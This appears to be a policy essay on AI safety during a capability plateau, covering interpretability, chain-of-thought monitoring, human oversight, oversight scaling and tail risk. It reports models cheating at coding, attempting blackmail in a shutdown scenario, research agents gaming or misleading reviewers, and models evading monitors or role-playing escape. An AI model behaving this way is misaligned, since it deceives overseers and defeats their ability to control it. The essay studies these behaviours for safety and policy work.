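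A test on another model with a planted flaw shows how easily an auditor could miss such a flaw by examining the wrong requests. This model had learned to cheat at programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to answer. These words appeared less often after safety training but did not disappear. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of the flaw.

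The researchers also studied a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After they removed its internal directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 per cent. An auditor who looked only at its behaviour in the original scenario would have seen no sign that it might attempt blackmail.

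But the same scenario shows why a list of words doesn't reveal an intention. Before the model began to answer, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", yet the unaltered model never attempted blackmail. An alarm triggered by such words would flag models that consider blackmail and reject it.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. It can only show concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token, and it might miss harmful behaviour that the model has practised heavily. Some of the token lists it produces make no sense to people. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which supports the basic method but doesn't test its value for audits.

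False alarms would be a serious problem for anyone who used the lens on a live system. If a system handles 10 million requests a day and misbehaves in ten of them, a monitor that catches all ten but also flags one in 1,000 harmless requests will produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. On a plateau, engineers could spend years learning which words are normal for a particular system and using that knowledge to reduce false alarms. If they cut false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless requests, about one alarm in 11 would be real, and people could reasonably investigate them all.

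### Research that improves while models don't

If AI systems can do safety research, that research could speed up during a plateau even though the systems don't improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result with the others. The search lasted up to 48 hours.

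For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the new method closed. They combined the results of three to five tests for each problem using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for exploiting flaws in how the model's success was measured). Scores for all ten problems also improved on a test that the agents had not seen.

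For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. On the seven problems that people tried, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favoured the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, and that difference is probably more important than which of them scored higher.

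This study is about training models to behave better, not about explaining them. Its method worked because the agents had a score to improve, and nobody has a comparable score for how well an explanation captures a model. Researchers could create one by hiding flaws in models, letting agents develop detectors, and scoring the detectors on flaws the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues don't propose this, and it would work only for flaws that people can think of planting.

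Agents might also cheat, as they did in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by luck, but a few tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than ability, because serious failures may show up only after days of work, making each experiment slow. In a plateau, alignment research would no longer have to keep up with growing ability, but the experiments would still be slow.

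### Whether the written reasoning stays readable

Developers can also monitor a system by reading its chain of thought, usually with another model that flags signs of bad intent. This serves much the same purpose as examining the model's internals. It can work because a standard model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can reason before each word. For hard problems, it has to write down intermediate steps.

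In mid-2025, some OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI uses the term to mean the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, according to *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*. The Stack reports that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

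OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. Its *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the danger of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which the model can do without writing much down. This is somewhat reassuring about difficult, long-running sabotage, but a system could do a lot of harm through simple actions, such as deleting files. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

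Astra is a looped Transformer, which means it can pass its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a word. So more of its reasoning can happen without leaving any text. Forkast attributes less readable reasoning to this design, but the cause is not clear. According to Fortune (2026), the safety experts who objected were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

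A plateau would make such a standard easier to adopt, because a company that kept its models' reasoning readable would be less afraid of losing to competitors with better models. But companies would still compete on price, and written reasoning is expensive. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer, cutting the reasoning by 90 per cent reduces its output by three quarters. Looping would offset some of that saving. A developer could make this change without improving the model's abilities, so capability scores would stay flat while monitoring got worse.

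A plateau without a standard seems more likely to erode readable reasoning than to preserve it. Developers would have an incentive to cut costs for as long as the plateau lasted, while most of the benefits of monitoring would go to others. Large customers could change that by refusing to buy systems they can't monitor, but they would need a common measure to compare systems.

### If the architecture changes

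Researchers could spend ten years studying one kind of model before developers replace it with another. The J-lens is designed for models with a fixed sequence of layers and uses one matrix for each layer. In a looped model, the same layer may do different work on each pass, so researchers would at least have to adapt the method. A detailed map of one model's features might be almost useless for a model with a different design.

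Some knowledge would survive a change of architecture. Amodei recalls that researchers first found neurons for recognisable concepts in image models, then found similar ones in language models. Collections of planted flaws would also keep much of their value, since researchers could train the same flaws into the new kind of model and see which detectors still worked. The skills needed to run such tests would remain useful too. Funders who want protection against a change of architecture should therefore put more money into test methods and training people to use them, and less into exhaustive maps of one model.

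The J-lens is fairly easy to rebuild for each model, since it requires only a sample of texts and one calculation. Tools that are easy to rebuild benefit less from a plateau than feature maps do, but the end of the plateau also sets them back less.

### Can people simply check the work?

If AI levels off near human ability, interpretability might seem less important, because people could judge its output. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* reports a warning against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't responsibly use or regulate a technology without fully understanding its internals. Hospitals employ surgeons based on their qualifications and results, without scanning their brains for bad intentions, and can dismiss a surgeon who does harm.

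This is a good argument about the quality of work. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge design is safe should check the design, and a list of words from inside the model would add very little. For most everyday uses of AI, improving how the work is checked is probably a better use of effort than interpretability.

A good track record is much weaker evidence about a model's intentions. A thousand sound pieces of code don't show that a model would refuse to insert a security flaw if it had something to gain. Amodei compares testing for deception through behaviour alone to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may produce some information but isn't reliable. People can't reliably judge each other's intentions either, but a million copies of a model might all share one hidden motive, unlike the surgeons in a hospital. If the model is waiting for a particular opportunity,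 all the copies could act on it, however good their records had been.

When people can judge a model's outputs, interpretability is less useful for checking ordinary work, but it is just as useful for detecting a shared hidden goal. The value of detecting one depends on how likely such goals are, and the lack of good evidence on that is a reason to look for them.

### Nanda's doubts about detecting deception

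Nanda used to believe interpretability offered a realistic way to make powerful systems highly safe. He now thinks his colleagues hold it to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Both methods have deep flaws. Interpretability tools produce errors, and researchers have no true description of a model to check their results against. It is also hard to prove that a model contains no deception, because a researcher who finds none may have missed it.

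A plateau would give researchers time to reduce the errors, and they could check their methods against flaws they had planted themselves. But proving that a model has no flaws would remain almost as hard as it is now, because a detector that finds every planted flaw might still miss one that arose naturally.

Nanda still considers interpretability worth funding as one of several imperfect methods. If behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of deceptive models and an internal detector misses half, using both will miss only 10 per cent, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the detector also misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, it adds nothing. A mediocre detector can therefore be more useful than a good one if the reasons it fails overlap less with those of the behavioural tests.

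He also told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert" to probes, small, simple classifiers that test for one chosen property in a model's internal numbers. In 2025 he would have tried chain-of-thought monitoring before interpretability, but the results for GPT-6 Astra weaken the case for doing so.

His pessimism is mainly about superintelligence. He expects less capable systems to be much easier to evaluate and control, and he thinks interpretability would be worth investing in even if it helped only with them. His critique therefore applies least to a plateau near human level. He also says he can't predict what would happen if large numbers of human-level AI researchers worked on the problem. On a plateau with cheap copies, developers could find out, though they would have to check the work of systems whose honesty they were still trying to establish.

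### What funders and regulators could ask for

In 2025, Amodei opposed a legal requirement to scan models because interpretability methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should require. But he supported making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. The 2026 results strengthen the case for disclosure but don't change his conclusion about mandatory scans.

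A regulator could reasonably require three things of developers now, whether or not capability levels off. The first is to report which interpretability methods they tried on each major model and what they found, including failures. The second is to measure how well each model's written reasoning can be monitored, using the same published tests each time, and to explain any large drop before release. The third is to let independent researchers examine a model's internals under secure conditions, because outsiders can't check a developer's claims about a closed model from its answers alone. The monitorability tests are the most urgent because companies are already choosing their next architectures.

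The best investment for funders is probably a large, shared set of models, some with planted flaws and some clean, that is kept secret from the people who build detectors. It would help researchers compare tools now and would become more valuable each year if capability leveled off. Funders could also pay for automated research on detectors, with people checking a sample of the results for cheating.

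Requiring a model to pass a scan before release would be premature, as would letting a developer skip behavioural tests because a scan found nothing. Banning looped models would also be premature, because nobody has shown how much looping reduces monitorability. A mandatory scan would become more reasonable if a detector found most planted flaws in blind trials run by outsiders, raised few alarms on clean models and worked on more than one developer's systems. Even establishing the false-alarm rate would require testing many clean models, because a detector that raised no alarms on 50 of them could still have a true rate as high as 6 per cent.

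## Human oversight of systems about as able as their overseers

Until researchers can reliably detect bad intentions inside a model, companies and regulators have to depend largely on people watching what it does. The argument from a plateau assumes that people can do this well when a system is not much more capable than they are. Whether they can depends on the kind of oversight, how much work they have to check and how long they stay good at checking it.

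### Approving, supervising and reviewing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, an employee who clicks "approve" on every request isn't providing oversight, even if company records show that a person made each decision.

People can oversee a system before it acts, while it acts or afterwards:

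| Arrangement | Example | What the overseer needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A clerk releases every payment that an agent prepares | Time to check each payment | Approval becomes a habit |
| Supervising, with power to intervene | A controller watches delivery robots and can stop any of them | Early warning and time to react | The system acts before the person can |
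| Reviewing afterwards | An inspector checks a sample of last month's benefit decisions | Good records and a way to reverse mistakes | The harm is already permanent |

Approving each action, which looks like the strictest form of oversight, is practical only when actions are few or very important. Most organisations will need a mixture of methods. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, a developer might look for declining accuracy across thousands of scans, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system.

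Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. The lowest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. Error detection requires the person to notice bad results and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. Similar ability helps with handover, because someone who can do a job can take it over. It helps less with error detection, because people who can write a good contract may still overlook a mistake in one they are reading quickly.

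### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

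- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

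Nobody has to comply with these duties yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The new dates, given in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in education and the courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers.

Many agents may never fall under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They also think the Act's oversight rules suit agents badly, because agents are meant to work largely without people.

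They argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release. A plateau would make that assumption more accurate, but an agent can behave quite differently in a new setting even if its abilities never change. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. It lost money at first, but did much better in Anthropic's offices with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO". At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

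Article 14 also doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee or require anyone to measure how many mistakes overseers catch. A company could train an employee well and provide a working stop button, but still assign that person far more cases than anyone could read.

### Does similar ability make oversight work?

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed, without stating it, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can follow a minister's reasons, judge the results and remove the minister. Rost asks what would happen to these checks if a superintelligent system held limited public authority.

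Central banks show how the checks work when the overseen institution knows more than its overseers, but not vastly more. Most legislators couldn't set interest rates well, but they can read a bank's published minutes, question its governor with help from staff economists, see whether inflation met its target and replace the leadership. These checks rest on three forms of accountability, which Rost calls transparency, answerability and sanctionability. The three are partly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee that can judge its results.

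Rost argues that a radical difference in ability would make these checks fail together. If overseers can't evaluate a system's performance without its help, they can't make sense of its records, test its explanations or know when to punish it. Adding more checks of the same kind would then achieve little.

Rost doesn't discuss a plateau, but if the argument is right, one near human level would keep AI systems in the range where separate checks can compensate for each other's weaknesses. That would be a considerable advantage, and it would make ordinary institutions such as courts, inspectors and professional bodies worth strengthening.

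Rost calls a difference radical once overseers can no longer judge a system independently, so it is nearly true by definition that oversight fails beyond that point. The paper gives no way to tell in advance how large a difference would be too large. To the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail criteria taken from democratic theory, Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria. This is a fair defence of the criteria, but it doesn't show at what point oversight would start to fail.

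Overseers who are about as able as a system may also need access to its workings and the authority to demand it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and Rost cites research in which it did no better than untrained volunteers. But its developer treated its workings as a trade secret and the court could not compel disclosure, so the court only warned judges about the tool's limitations.

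### How success depends on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to put numbers on how well a weaker system can oversee a stronger one. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to evade it, and they start from the Elo formula, which chess organisations use to predict results from players' ratings. If the system's rating is higher than the overseer's by *gap* points, the overseer's chance of winning is

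P = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)).

With a gap of 200 points, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so P = 1/4.16, or 0.24. The last column of this table, an added calculation, gives the number of independent checks needed for a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

| Gap | Chance that one check succeeds | Independent checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 11 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 32 |
| 800 | 0.01 | About 300 |

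The basic formula gives equally able players equal chances of winning, which isn't realistic for oversight because it may be easier to hide a flaw than to find one, or the reverse. Engels and colleagues therefore give each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an evader in each game. Each rating is flat until the model has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line as ability increases, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. If a model's rating as overseer is 200 points above an equally able opponent's rating as evader, the overseer wins 76 per cent of the time instead of 50.

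Researchers tested oversight with language models in four games. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, a model role-plays an escape from its developer while a monitor tries to prevent it.

Debate gave the most encouraging results. On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector, though mainly because more capable attackers were better at writing flaws that worked, not at hiding them.

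Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed when the system's general ability was 400 points above the overseer's. They allowed the overseer to work in steps, using each newly trusted system to check a slightly stronger one, and chose the number of steps that worked best. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

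No people took part in these games, and the researchers had to instruct the models to deceive, so the percentages are poor predictions of how an engineer would do against a near-human system. The games are more useful as evidence that success depends on the task as well as on the difference in general ability. An organisation can therefore improve oversight by choosing tasks that favour the checker, for instance by requiring an agent to submit short programs with tests instead of one very long program.

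A plateau would keep new models from widening the gap, but it wouldn't necessarily make oversight good. If the gap stayed at 200 points, an organisation could measure its success rate, decide that 24 per cent was too low and add checks until the combined rate was acceptable. If the gap grew to 800 points, the same organisation would need about 300 checks instead of 11. Both of these figures assume that the checks fail independently, but ten reviewers with the same training, or ten copies of one AI reviewer, might all miss the same flaw.

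### What happens when people work with AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

The experiments mostly used older systems, but if this pattern holds for newer ones, a near-human plateau would fall close to the point where human involvement stops improving results and starts making them worse. An expert working with an AI system of ordinary professional ability might improve its results, while an ordinary professional overseeing an expert-level system might worsen that system's results. Even then, a small loss of overall accuracy could be worth accepting if people prevented a few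 very harmful mistakes.

Pairing a human with an equally accurate AI system doesn't automatically improve decisions. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 64 per cent of questions, both be wrong on 4 per cent and disagree on 32 per cent. A doctor who always knew whom to trust in a disagreement would be right 96 per cent of the time. One who guessed, or always deferred to the AI, would still be right only 80 per cent of the time.

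Automation bias makes this worse, because the reviewer may accept the machine's answer without forming an opinion first. A reviewer as able as the system can still do this, and may be more likely to if the system is usually right. Accountability can help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

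Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, questions whether laws should rely on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight can do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shifting blame to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt it.

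Many of the algorithms that concerned Green were simple scoring tools, far less capable than the people using them, so a plateau near human level would not answer his criticism. But a plateau would make it easier to meet his demand for evidence, because a trial of how well people oversee a system would still be relevant several years later.

### When there is too much to check

Oversight can also fail because there is too much work to review. If an AI system makes 4,000 changes to a program each week and a team can review 400, people can review only a tenth of them, even if every reviewer is as good a programmer as the system. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

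*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and about 196,000 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

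| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of changes grew so much, the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39 = 1.67), even though their share fell. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11 = 9.0). Half of all changes received a human approval without any comment, before and after.

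It is less clear whether this did any damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps much of the lost human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers replaced it adequately. But they warn that reversals are a crude measure that can miss incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Reversals would be an even worse guide to deliberate sabotage, since developers have no reason to reverse a change if its flaw is well hidden.

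This was one company with unlimited spending on AI tools, so its experience may be more extreme than most. It is still relevant to a plateau because the company's problem came from using AI more, and companies could keep increasing their use for years after the models stopped improving.

### Losing the ability to oversee

Overseers may also get worse at their jobs during a long plateau. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose skills they no longer practise. They still have to take over in the situations the machine can't handle.

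Suppose an overseer and an AI system start with equal Elo ratings. The system never improves, but the overseer loses 20 points a year through lack of practice. After ten years the gap is 200 points, and the overseer's chance of success has fallen from 50 to 24 per cent. Tracking only the AI's abilities would not reveal this decline. The 20-point figure is invented, but any steady loss of skill would have the same kind of effect.

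Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments from 2026 in which Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average did not save a significant amount of time. This is good evidence that AI can interfere with learning a skill, but much weaker evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have, which would take years to test.

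Overseers as a group may lose skill mainly through staff turnover. If 5 per cent of the remaining people who learned the job before AI leave each year, about 40 per cent will have gone after ten years. Their successors may have spent their whole careers approving AI work and never learned to do the job themselves.

A plateau could also improve oversight. People who work with the same system for years can learn its habits, such as the kinds of calculation it gets wrong or the phrases it uses when it is guessing. A plateau would preserve this knowledge, some of which becomes obsolete when a new model replaces the old one. Whether overseers get better or worse probably depends on how much they actually check the system's work.

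### How the requirements should change

Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to oversee a system. If regulators expected a plateau, they could use that period to make sure oversight works. The rules suggested here are inferred from evidence on volume, human performance and skill, and nobody has tested them together.

A team that cannot review every change can cover more of the expected harm by choosing which changes to review according to risk. Suppose it can review 400 of 4,000 weekly changes, and that 200 of the 4,000 affect payments, security or other critical functions and account for 80 per cent of the expected harm. If the team picks its 400 at random, it will cover 10 per cent of the total expected harm on average. If it reviews all 200 critical changes and picks the other 200 at random from the remaining 3,800, it will cover about 81 per cent on average (80 + 20 × 200/3,800).

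Random sampling is important because people may misjudge which changes are risky, and an AI system trying to avoid review could make a dangerous change look routine. For the same reason, the system that did the work shouldn't decide which risk group the work belongs to. Other warnings, including from a monitor that reads the system's chain of thought, can add cases to the sample but shouldn't remove any.

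An organisation can measure how well its reviewers detect errors by inserting known mistakes into the work they review and counting how many they catch. It then removes any they missed before anyone uses the work. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 mistakes, their true detection rate is probably between about 67 and 89 per cent. Regulators could require a minimum rate for each critical task. They should also limit false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every mistake by rejecting everything.

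Testing reviewers with deliberately inserted mistakes would reveal both automation bias and gradual loss of skill, and a plateau in AI capability would make the results easy to compare from year to year. These tests can't show how well reviewers would catch kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought to insert.

If a team can do *R* reviews a week and the rules require people to review a share *s* of the work, the system should produce no more than *R*/*s* pieces of work a week. Suppose people must review every critical change and one in ten of the others. If 5 per cent of changes are critical, *s* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, so 400 reviews a week allow about 2,760 changes. A company that wanted 4,000 changes a week would have to pay for 580 reviews.

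He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output, and decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. For irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending money abroad, a fixed delay would also give a supervisor time to intervene. Limits on output would be expensive, and companies that ignored them could undercut the rest, so voluntary limits probably wouldn't last. Regulators should limit output only where mistakes can do serious harm.

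Overseers need regular, protected time to do the work without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand. New staff should spend some time doing a job before they approve an AI system's work on it. If this training took one day in ten, companies under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to drop it.

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) argues that current regulation assumes people can oversee AI but provides no way to develop that ability. It calls for teaching the ability at every level of education. The argument is theoretical, and general lessons in critical thinking seem less likely to help a reviewer than practice at the job. But the paper is right that a legal duty doesn't create the skill. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, also treats a company's approach to oversight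 and its ability to maintain workers' skills as separate matters. A company could have strict approval rules while its workers slowly lost the ability to apply them.

If only one of these changes were possible, measuring reviewer performance would be the best choice. It would show whether a company needed smaller workloads or more training, and whether its human oversight had any effect.

### Research without people in the loop

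Sampling and training depend on people still directing the work. In September 2026, Narayanan proposed regulating fully closed AI research loops, in which AI systems choose the experiments, run them and use the results to build better AI systems, with no person making decisions along the way.

The proposal wouldn't stop any publicly known project. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It adds that AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated, so a regulator would need that information before it could enforce a rule.

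Some people who oppose broader restrictions support the idea. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, favours laws that keep people in practical control of how AI develops its successors. It also warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since researchers have long done this.

It is difficult to define what counts as a person in the loop. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do this without understanding the work. A company could therefore comply with a ban on closed loops by having an employee sign off on each experiment.

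One proposal, comprehension audits, would test whether people understand the research they are responsible for. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop developing that work, and hold back any release that depends on it, until they could. After repeated failures, the team would lose its permission to release anything. The auditor wouldn't expect anyone to explain the model's internal workings beyond what the field already understands.

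These audits remain a proposal. Passing one would show that somebody understood the work, but not that they could spot sabotage in it. Staff could also prepare explanations for the projects they expected an auditor to choose. The audits would still give regulators a workable definition of an open loop, as one in which someone who can explain the last experiment decides whether to run the next.

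## The objection from rare catastrophes

Even if a plateau is the most likely future, building policy around it could be a mistake. If the less likely futures contain most of the expected harm, a policy designed for a plateau neglects most of the harm it is meant to prevent. This is an argument from tail risk, the risk of improbable but extremely harmful outcomes.

The argument is usually about what happens if the plateau never arrives or ends early. But a catastrophe might not require superhuman ability, in which case it could also happen during the plateau.

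### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the plateau holds. If the plateau fails, the world's expected loss is *L*, and the precaution prevents a share *r* of that loss. If the probability of failure is *p*, the precaution prevents *prL* on average, so it is worth taking when *p* > *C*/(*rL*).

*L* is an average over failed plateaus, most of which might do little harm. If one in twenty led to a disaster that did 4,000 units of harm and the others did none, *L* would be 200.

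With *C* = 1, *L* = 200 and *r* = 0.25, the precaution is worth taking if the plateau has more than a 2 per cent chance of failing. With *r* = 0.05, the threshold is 10 per cent. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of a plateau should therefore take the more effective precaution and reject the less effective one. If the chance of a plateau near human level is at most about one in three, both are easily worth taking.

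Precautions can also do harm. An agency with emergency powers over all AI development might abuse them even if the plateau lasts. If the plateau ends, the agency might also make the disaster worse, since anyone who captured or misled it would control all AI development. The table uses invented figures for both kinds of harm.

| Side effect of the precaution | Threshold if *r* = 0.25 | Threshold if *r* = 0.05 |
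|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% |
| Harm of 3 units whether or not the plateau lasts | 8% | 40% |
| Raises the loss from a failed plateau by 4% | 2.4% | 50% |
| Both | 9.5% | Never pays |

A weak precaution can do more harm than good even if its side effects would be acceptable in an effective one. If a precaution causes more loss than it prevents, no probability of failure can justify it. People who disagree about drastic measures may therefore disagree mainly about whether the measures work, even when they argue about the probability of disaster.

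### Fat tails

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known case that very unlikely disasters can dominate a calculation like this one. His main example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) was global warming, so applying his argument to AI extends it.

Weitzman starts from the fact that people estimate risks from limited data, so they are unsure how much outcomes vary. Allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes much more likely. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a known average. If its spread is also known, the chance of a result more than four standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 32,000. If someone has to estimate the spread from five observations, the chance is about 1 in 190. More data would narrow the difference, but there may never be enough data about the largest disasters.

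A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10 units, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the total would be only about 1.1 units.

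Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem. William Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, takes it to mean that society's expected loss from such events can be indefinitely large, which would make ordinary cost-benefit analysis unusable. But he stresses that this holds only under limited conditions on both the kind of uncertainty and how strongly people dislike risk.

One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to limit the loss, since humanity can only lose everything once. If the worst possible loss in the example is a million units, the expected loss is 6. Raising the limit to a billion increases the expected loss to 9. It is now finite, but it depends on the value somebody puts on human extinction, which economics can't settle.

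The theorem also applies too widely to be much of a guide. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war have uncertain tails too, and a government can't spend without limit on each. A drastic precaution could also have a fat tail, such as a small chance of permanent dictatorship, and comparing one unlimited loss with another gives no answer.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The basic idea seems right. Not knowing how bad an outcome could be is a reason to take more care, even if it doesn't justify unlimited sacrifices to prevent that outcome.

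### Probabilities that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. An insurer can point to thousands of similar drivers. An astronomer can observe many small asteroid impacts and use physics to work out how often large ones should happen. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past events and no reliable model, so the forecaster is left with personal judgement.

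Those judgements vary widely. In FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though they had spent months trying to persuade each other.

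A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't do much to show that they can estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. So someone who gives 1 per cent to events with a one in a million chance could have an excellent record for an entire career.

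They also argue on political grounds that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that governments owe an explanation to the people those restrictions burden. Multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything, much as in Pascal's wager, where the infinite loss from being wrong is supposed to justify religious belief.

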